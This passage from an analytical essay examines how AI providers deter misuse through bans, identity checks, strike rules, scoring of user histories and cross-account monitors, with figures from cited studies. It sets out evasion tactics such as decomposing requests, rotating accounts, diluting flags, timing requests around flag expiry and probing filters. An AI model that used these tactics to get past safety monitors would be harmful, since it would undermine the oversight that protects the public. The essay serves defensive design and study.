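Anthropic may warn users, suspend them or terminate their access. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That is nearly eight times the 1.45 million bans that Anthropic (2026) reported for the second half of 2025.

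The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they do not show how many bans followed blocked requests. A single reseller may account for thousands of bans. The increase could reflect better detection, more fake accounts or more users.

Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of all bans. Neither percentage is the error rate, because the operator of a fake account has little reason to appeal and some wrongly banned people don't appeal.

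In the same six months, Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. About 84% came from matching files against known abuse images, which is more certain than a classifier's judgement about a conversation.

OpenAI's published commitments concern violence more than ordinary misuse. In a letter, O'Leary says that the company bans accounts for violating its policy on violent activities and tries to detect people who return. It has also relaxed its criteria for referring accounts to the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI may treat the risk as imminent. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account. O'Leary also promises a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of repeat violators and periodic reviews of the thresholds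 that OpenAI's automated systems use, but does not say how many accounts the company bans or refers.

A new account restores the access a ban removed, but it does not end an investigation that began with a police referral. The strike model leaves out this difference. A referral is a threat, however, only if the police can identify the person behind the account.

### Identity checks

A passport is much harder to replace than a phone number, so identity checks raise the price of an account. They also make it easier to link accounts and trace their owner. People can still get new accounts, though. DomainTools found a wholesaler offering TikTok accounts labelled as having passed China's real-name verification.

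Anthropic says it may ask for identification when an account shows signs of unauthorized resale or use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail the check. Most honest users never face this check, but a reseller with thousands of accounts may need thousands of convincing identities. However, an account can do harm before anything about it looks suspicious.

For the most dangerous subjects, a provider could check customers before giving them access. For example, it could remove advanced biology from its general model and offer a separate biology model only to customers who show identification. Several automated monitors would screen each exchange, and staff would review the most suspicious 0.1%. The provider would permanently ban anyone caught trying to make a weapon and report them to the police.

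The monitors would not need to be very reliable. Suppose they catch a harmful request only 5% of the time, but making a weapon takes 100 requests. The chance of catching the person before the end is

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

A long project favors the provider here because the person has to avoid detection 100 times in a row, whereas in the strike model they need only one pass before the ban. Identity checks make each detection matter. If accounts cost $1 and nobody checked who owned them, the same monitors would still catch the person about five times in 100 requests, but replacing the accounts would cost only about $5.

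The calculation has weak points:

- It assumes that the monitors have a fresh chance of catching each request. Somebody who finds a disguise that reliably fools them could complete all 100.
- With 200 people trying, there is about a 70% chance that at least one finishes undetected. The provider could respond by tightening the monitors or closing the service whenever several investigations are open at once.
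- It doesn't apply if one or two exceptionally good answers are enough.
- Honest biologists may prefer a competitor that is less likely to ban them, which gives every provider a reason to be lenient.

Anthropic now favors a similar arrangement. Its September report describes researchers who worked on toxins that could become medicines or weapons. Its classifier allowed most of their requests. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably judge intent in such work, and that programs for trusted users are the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biology abilities.

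### Visible and hidden sanctions

Telling people immediately that they have received a strike teaches them the rule. An honest user can then stop or appeal, and a curious one learns that blocks have consequences. If the provider records flags silently, someone blocked many times will conclude that blocks have none, as in the earlier example where the estimated chance of a ban fell from 20% to 1%. A visible warning would counter that impression, although the mixed results of the HOPE trials are a reason not to expect too much from speed alone.

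A visible sanction also gives an attacker information. Anthropic described a case in which a company sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company could tell which ones worked and used those techniques in a larger campaign.

Under a three-strike rule that flagged every failure, the same experiment would have used up about 4,000 accounts. These would cost about $1,000 in total if each account cost as much as an American phone verification, and $400,000 if each cost $100. An attacker can keep buying cheap accounts to test the filter, so the provider can be more open about its decisions when accounts are expensive.

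The provider could hide the block by returning a worse answer without notice. The attacker would then have to check every answer. At a 5% pass rate, it takes 20 answers on average to get a genuine one. Checking 20 answers by hand at $20 each costs $400, while sending the 20 requests by script costs 20 cents. If a program can check the answers, which is sometimes possible with code, the attacker avoids this extra expense. A hidden block also doesn't deter people who don't know about it.

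Fable 5 briefly hid its restriction on requests about developing frontier AI models, though its blocks in cybersecurity and biology were visible from the start. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic estimated the hidden restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

The day after the model's release, Anthropic said it would make the restriction visible and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". One researcher had objected to losing access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Users who can't tell whether a bad answer is deliberate have reason to distrust other bad answers too, so hiding blocks can harm many more people than those blocked.

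A less deceptive option is to show each block but delay the ban. The attacker then can't easily tell which requests led to the ban, and the provider has time to find connected accounts. Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organization instead of banning them one by one. If it banned each account as soon as it looked suspicious, the organization could learn what gave that account away and change the others.

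But if the provider delays the ban, the attacker can keep trying until it takes effect. Suppose the pass rate is 1% and a person makes 100 more tries between the third flag and the ban. The chance of success on that account rises from 3% to 64%, and the average number of accounts needed for one success falls from 34 to fewer than two. A longer delay raises the chance of success only if it allows more tries. A provider that delays bans therefore needs a strict cap on flagged requests before the ban. If the cap allows ten more tries instead of 100, the chance of success is 12%.

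The provider can also announce that repeated flags lead to a ban and, for serious violations, a police report, without revealing which blocks count or when the ban will come. Honest users would know the consequences, and attackers would learn less from each attempt. An immediate warning seems better for minor violations, where most offenders are probably curious or careless. For a suspected weapons project or a network of fake accounts, a warning would probably do more harm by revealing what was detected than good by teaching the rules.

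## Scoring a user's history instead of each request

A strike rule counts a user's flags and ignores their unflagged requests. Cumulative scoring treats every filter result, flag or no flag, as evidence about the user. The provider adds up the evidence and acts when the total is high enough.

### Adding up evidence

The weight of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing it from an attacker divided by the chance of seeing it from an ordinary user. Suppose a filter flags 95% of harmful requests and 0.05% of ordinary ones, the refusal rate Anthropic measured in its shadow deployment. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.0005, or 1,900.

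Suppose also that 1 user in 100,000 is an attacker, and that attackers send only harmful requests. Before a user sends anything, the odds that they are an attacker are 1 to 99,999. Each flag multiplies those odds by 1,900, as long as flags are independent.

| Flags in a row | Odds of misuse | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99,999 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 1 to 53 | 2% |
| 2 | 36 to 1 | 97% |
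| 3 | 69,000 to 1 | over 99.99% |

One flag is strong evidence, but ordinary users far outnumber attackers. If everyone sent one request and the provider banned everyone it flagged, it would ban about 53 innocent people for every attacker.

An unflagged request is also evidence about the user. The filter passes 5% of an attacker's requests and 99.95% of ordinary ones, so each unflagged request divides the odds that the user is an attacker by about 20.

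In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald turned this arithmetic into a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The tester chooses two error rates: α, the chance of accusing an innocent person, and β, the chance of clearing a guilty one. After each observation, the tester multiplies all the likelihood ratios so far. The test ends with an accusation if the product reaches about (1 − β)/α and with an acquittal if it falls to about β/(1 − α).

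With α at 0.1% and β at 5%, the upper limit is 950, so a single flag is enough to accuse someone. That α is too high when attackers are rare, because it could mean 100 false accusations for every attacker. Lowering α to 1 in 100,000 raises the limit to 95,000, and an accusation then takes two flags in a row.

A provider can't safely clear any user for good, since one with a clean record may begin an attack tomorrow. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026), a paper on audits of AI providers, describes a version of the test with no lower limit. The auditor rejects the assumption of innocence once the product reaches 1/α, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it stays at or below α however long the audit runs.

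Such a test reaches a decision faster when the two kinds of behavior differ more. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) used sequential tests to check whether an AI service was secretly replacing the model it advertised with another. One of the tests detected two substitutions after about 28 and 68 queries on average. When only the randomness setting differed, it detected the change within 200 queries less than 1% of the time.

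### Three flags in a month

The 97% figure applies to someone who sent only two requests, both of which were flagged. Most people send many more, and a heavy user can collect several false flags by chance. Someone who sends 1,000 ordinary requests a month gets an average of 0.5 false flags. If flags are independent, about 9% of such users get at least two in a month and 1.4% get at least three.

Suppose a provider has a million users who each send 1,000 requests a month. Ten of them are attackers who each hide ten harmful requests among ordinary ones. Nearly all the attackers reach each of the limits below.

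| Flags needed in a month | Ordinary users who reach the limit | Share of accused users who are attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14,400 | 0.07% |
| 4 | 1,750 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 172 | 5% |
| 6 | 14 | 41% |
| 7 | 1 | 91% |

A three-strike rule would therefore work very badly for this provider, while a seven-strike rule would work well. The right number depends on how many requests a person sends, so a fixed number is too strict for heavy users or too lenient for light ones.

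### A virologist's flags

False positives cluster on certain ordinary users, because people are often flagged for questions their jobs require. A virologist may ask about the same pathogen every day for legitimate reasons, and if the filter wrongly flags one of those questions, it will probably flag the next one too. The table doesn't account for this, because it assumes that false positives fall on ordinary users at random.

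Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is a virologist and that the filter flags half of a virologist's harmless requests. Virologists are so rare that the average false positive rate can still be 0.05%. One flag still means a 2% chance of misuse, but two flags in a row now mean a 26% chance instead of 97%, because most people with two flags are virologists.

Raising the limit doesn't solve this. A virologist who sends only 20 requests a month collects about ten flags, more than the limit of seven that worked well in the table. Among a million users, about 94 of the 100 virologists would reach that limit, along with the ten attackers and one unlucky person from another field, so about nine in ten of the accused would be innocent.

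*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that a sequential test keeps false alarms under control even when flags are not independent, provided that the chance of an innocent request being flagged never exceeds the test's assumed rate, whatever has happened before. Virologists break this condition because their next request has a 50% chance of being flagged, far above the assumed 0.05%.

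The provider could assume a 50% false positive rate for everybody. The guarantee would then hold for virologists, but each flag would multiply the odds by 1.9 instead of 1,900, and reaching a limit of 100,000 would take 18 flags in a row. Using a higher rate only for people who work in virology would be better, but an attacker can claim to be a virologist, so the provider has to verify such claims.

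### Harmless requests and old flags

Attackers can also lower their scores by sending harmless requests. If the provider assumes that attackers send only harmful requests, each unflagged request divides the estimated odds of the user being an attacker by 20, and three unflagged requests more than offset one flag.

The provider can instead assume that only 1% of an attacker's requests are harmful. A flag then multiplies the odds of misuse by 20, and an unflagged request divides them by only 1.01. If a user's flags are independent, ten flags among 1,000 requests give odds of about 8,000 to 1 in favor of misuse. Detection is slower, however, because two flags in a row now mean only a 0.4% chance of misuse.

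Another remedy is to limit how much one harmless request can lower the score. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) does this in a monitor that looks for signs that a server is leaking a model's weights. At the setting it describes, no single response can cut the accumulated evidence by more than half. With the same limit, an attacker would need at least 11 harmless requests to cancel a flag worth 1,900, which a script could easily send.

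Giving no credit for harmless requests stops dilution completely, but it also means a heavy user's score can only go up. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which describes a detector for people who copy a model using its answers, warns that heavy users can face a high risk of a false alarm even when the rate per request is low. In its simulations, the most demanding legitimate users were people asking rapid questions before an exam. None set off the detector, but the top 5% scored at least 0.57 against a limit of 0.6.

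Old flags therefore have to count for less over time. Otherwise, an ordinary user sending 1,000 requests a month would average six false flags a year, and 39% of such users would reach seven within the year. The provider can delete flags after a fixed period or reduce their weight gradually.

When flags expire, an attacker can avoid a ban by spreading out requests. If seven flags in a month lead to a ban, the attacker can have six requests blocked every month and keep the account. If the filter misses 5% of harmful requests, six tries have a 26% chance of getting at least one through, and six tries a month for a year have a 97.5% chance. With a filter that misses 1 in 3,000, the chance over a year is only 2.4%. A provider with a weak filter therefore needs to keep flags for longer, which gives more innocent people high scores. Honest users rarely get flagged for plainly prohibited requests,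 so the provider could keep those flags much longer than flags for borderline ones.

### Review before a sanction

The score can't distinguish a virologist from an attacker who asks similar questions, so a person should review the account before the provider penalizes the user. The cost and benefit of this review depend on the score threshold that triggers it.

Suppose each review takes ten minutes. In the example above, a limit of three flags would send reviewers about 14,500 accounts a month, or roughly 2,400 hours of work. A limit of seven would send them 105 accounts, or less than 18 hours of work. The results below assume that reviewers confirm 95% of attackers and clear 95% of innocent people.

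| Flags needed for review | Attackers sanctioned | Innocent users sanctioned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 or 10 | About 725 |
| 7 | 9 or 10 | About 5 |

Review can't make up for a limit that is far too low. Even with the better limit, about a third of sanctions fall on innocent people after review, compared with nine in ten without it.

Reviewers may do worse than 95%, because they read the same words that misled the filter and know that it flagged them. They are likely to do better if they have information the filter lacked, such as the user's employer or what the user did with earlier answers. People who lose their accounts also need a way to appeal, since Anthropic has reversed some bans, which shows that mistakes do reach users. A mistaken ban on an honest researcher who depends on a single account may also do more harm than a correct ban does to a criminal with spare accounts.

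Because the score is uncertain, the provider can respond in stages. It might respond to a moderately high score by slowing the service or asking for proof of employment, and suspend the user only after a person has read the record. A virologist flagged at the first stage could resolve the matter in a day.

### Testing defences that remember users

Keeping a history also helps detect misuse that no single request reveals. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for attackers who pursue a harmful goal through requests that each look harmless. It includes 50 biology questions that models with safety training consistently refused. Weaker, unguarded models usually got these questions wrong, so an attacker gains from the stronger model's help.

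Detection is measured here by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard, judging one request at a time, scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.60 on covert requests. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

The history-based defence stores the 30 most suspicious requests from each user and has a classifier judge them together. In tests on histories of 10 to 400 requests, this raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the specially trained Llama Guard, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model. A simpler defence that stored the most recent requests failed when attackers sent enough harmless requests to push the harmful ones out of its memory.

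Brown and colleagues also report how often a flag was correct when each detector was set to catch 90% of harmful cases.

| Share of an attacker's requests that are harmful | Correct flags, judging single requests | Correct flags, judging histories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 16% | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17% |

Dilution ruined the single-request detector but barely affected the one that uses a user's history. The columns are not strictly comparable, because the first detector scores requests and the second scores users. More than four in five of the users flagged by the second detector were innocent. A real service presumably has a much smaller share of attackers than the test did, which would make the flags even less reliable. At this setting, a provider could use the defence to choose accounts for review but not to ban people automatically.

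The defence also assumes that the provider can link all of a person's requests to one account. Ten flags on one account can be overwhelming evidence of misuse, but if they are spread evenly across ten new accounts, each account has only a 2% chance of misuse. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could rotate accounts, but they argue that this costs money, may create patterns that the provider can spot, and would be harder if providers checked identities or payment details more strictly.

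### Looking for patterns across accounts

A provider that can't tell which accounts share an owner may still be able to link them by the content of their requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that groups similar requests from all users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reviews the most suspicious parts together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. About 99% of traffic never reaches this stage, so most users notice no delay.

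The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks in ordinary traffic. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best conventional monitor caught 55% at the same error rate. When the ratio was ten to one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87%. Its advantage narrows as the share of harmless traffic grows, and a large provider has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every attack.

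An error rate of 1.47% is high for a monitor that refuses requests by itself. If errors were independent, someone with 50 conversations in a month would have about an even chance of at least one wrongful refusal that month. During two months of red-teaming, the researchers also found that ambiguous examples stayed in the monitor's memory too long and raised its false positive rate. In response, they removed duplicates and showed the language model only the most suspicious examples.

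In the red-teaming, the monitor unexpectedly also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who kept trying reused variants of the same attack, even after switching accounts. A filter may judge a reworded request afresh, but the request still resembles the earlier ones. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues), which the UK's AISI announced in February 2026, found that automated probing of filters raises many flags, which favors monitoring across requests.

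### A limit on what history can reveal

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) proves that some attackers can't be exposed by any amount of history. These attackers need several answers, send only requests that honest people also send, and use identities that the provider can't connect. The harm comes from one person collecting all the answers, which the provider can't see.

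In the proof, the provider remembers all requests, knows exactly what each one would reveal, and has unlimited computing power. But it can't tell an attacker's request from an honest one, so it can stop a share of attacks only by turning away honest people who want the same answers.

The retry theorem says how well the attacker does when the provider must keep wrongful denials below a cap. The quantities are:

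- R is the number of times a person may try for each answer.
- β is the largest share of honest requests that the provider is willing to block, counting retries.
- d is the share of honest users whom the provider would have to turn away to stop every attack by the cheapest route.

The lowest success rate to which the provider can hold the attacker is

1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1)β))

or zero if that is negative. The formula follows from three steps.

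1. To stop an attacker, the provider has to block all R tries for some needed answer. If it does this to a share f of honest users, it stops a share f/d of attacks.
2. Each honest user it turns away sends R requests, all blocked. Everyone else sends one. The share of honest requests blocked is therefore β = fR/(1 + f(R − 1)).
3. Solving for f gives β/(R − (R − 1)β). When β is small, that is roughly β/R, so the same cap stops fewer attacks as R grows.

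In one numerical case, d is 0.0506 and the provider may block 1% of honest requests. Sun and colleagues also describe the provider's best case, in which honest requests for the same answers keep coming from recognizable groups of users, while attackers always appear as newcomers.

| Tries per answer | Attack success, d = 0.0506 | Attack success, provider's best case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% | 0% |
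| 2 | 90.1% | 37% |
| 16 | 98.75% | 92% |

The increase with R depends on how the provider counts wrongful denials. An honest person who is denied 16 times adds 16 to the total. If the provider counts that person once, the formula becomes 1 − f/d, and turning away 1% of honest users leaves attackers with an 80.2% success rate however often they retry. Counting people seems fairer than counting requests, so the theorem gives less reason to worry about retries than the table does, although a filter that lets attackers succeed 80% of the time is still very poor protection.

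Retrying also helps attackers learn. In a simulation, an attacker who adjusted based only on which requests the provider allowed typically succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never adjusted. The provider learns much less from the same decisions, because a block doesn't reveal whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user.

Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies, including no defence, on 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked directly. They also collected 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces of functionality, and set caps on wrongful denials of at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. No policy stopped the attacks while staying within both caps. On kinds of task that the defences had not seen, the policies within the caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first try and all of them by the second. One policy with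 perfect knowledge of what each request provided stopped every attack, but it denied more than 22% of the benign requests.

The test traffic was artificial, and its makeup affects the results. With only one benign request per attack request, one policy held attackers to a 40% success rate on the first try, but this rose to 84% by the fifth. History is therefore more useful for knowledge that few honest people ask for. There is no public data on how often real attackers use accounts that a provider can't link.

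The theorem doesn't apply to requests that are plainly harmful in themselves. When attackers are 1,900 times as likely as ordinary users to raise a flag, the flag reveals the information that Sun and colleagues' attackers conceal.

Even covert attackers lose their advantage if the provider obtains information from outside the requests. In the same test, a hypothetical defender who could see which answers reached the same person stopped every attack with no wrongful denials. In practice, reliably linking accounts would come closest to this. Making new identities harder to obtain also works, because it limits how many times an attacker can start afresh. In the provider's best case, cutting tries from 16 to two lowers the attacker's success rate from 92% to 37%. Sun and colleagues also mention controlling what people can do with the answers, for example by letting code run only in a restricted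 environment. All these measures make the service less convenient or less private for honest users.

### Penalty points for drivers

A score can also deter people if they know about it and fear what happens when it gets too high. Many countries score drivers this way. Each traffic violation adds points to a driver's record, the points lapse after a time, and a driver who collects too many loses their licence.

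*Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (Dionne, Pinquet and colleagues, 2011) studied Quebec's points system using records of about 40,000 drivers from 1983 to 1996. Points lapsed after two years, and the province suspended a driver's licence at 12 points, raised to 15 in 1990. An average violation carried 2.4 points, so a driver would lose their licence after about six violations in two years.

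Among drivers with up to seven points, those with more points were more likely to offend again. A driver with seven was 2.65 times as likely to commit another violation as a similar driver with none. In this range, the points mainly identified bad drivers. Beyond seven, the risk fell, and a driver who went from seven points to nine became 19% less likely to offend. The public insurer warned drivers when they passed seven points, which may have contributed to the change. Only 1.4% of drivers had that many.

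However, the risk of an accident kept rising until drivers had ten points. Dionne and colleagues suggest that drivers close to suspension may have paid more attention to radar without otherwise driving more safely. That would be restrictive deterrence, as with the computer intruders who saw a warning banner.

In December 1992 Quebec also began charging drivers with more points higher insurance premiums. Violations fell by 15%, although the expected cost of a violation rose by only about $12, on top of an average fine of $130. Drivers may have overestimated the new penalty. The change applied to the whole province, so the study had no comparison group, and something else may have caused part of the fall.

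Driving license points systems tend to lose their effect. *Driving licenses based on points systems* (Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño, 2012) combined 26 studies from around the world and found that accidents, deaths and injuries initially fell by 15% to 20%. The effect was strongest just after the system began and lasted about 16 months on average. A newer meta-analysis, *Assessing the Impact of Point-based License Systems on Road Safety* (Alonso, Faus and colleagues, 2025), found smaller reductions of 10% in deaths and 9% in non-fatal injuries.

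Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño blame the fading on too little enforcement of the points system. SWOV, a Dutch road safety institute, agrees that authorities probably can't sustain the necessary enforcement. One study in the meta-analysis, from the United Arab Emirates, found no significant effect on speeding because the police had no effective way to monitor traffic. The fading also fits the research on how offenders learn from going unpunished. A provider that announces a scoring system but seldom acts on the scores should expect any deterrent effect to fade in the same way.

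A banned user can replace an account more easily than a driver can replace a suspended licence. Spain and Malaysia also give drivers more to lose by awarding extra points for a clean record. A provider could similarly offer higher limits to accounts with a long clean history, and users would lose those limits if they started again with a new account. Attackers could still buy established accounts, but those cost much more than new ones.
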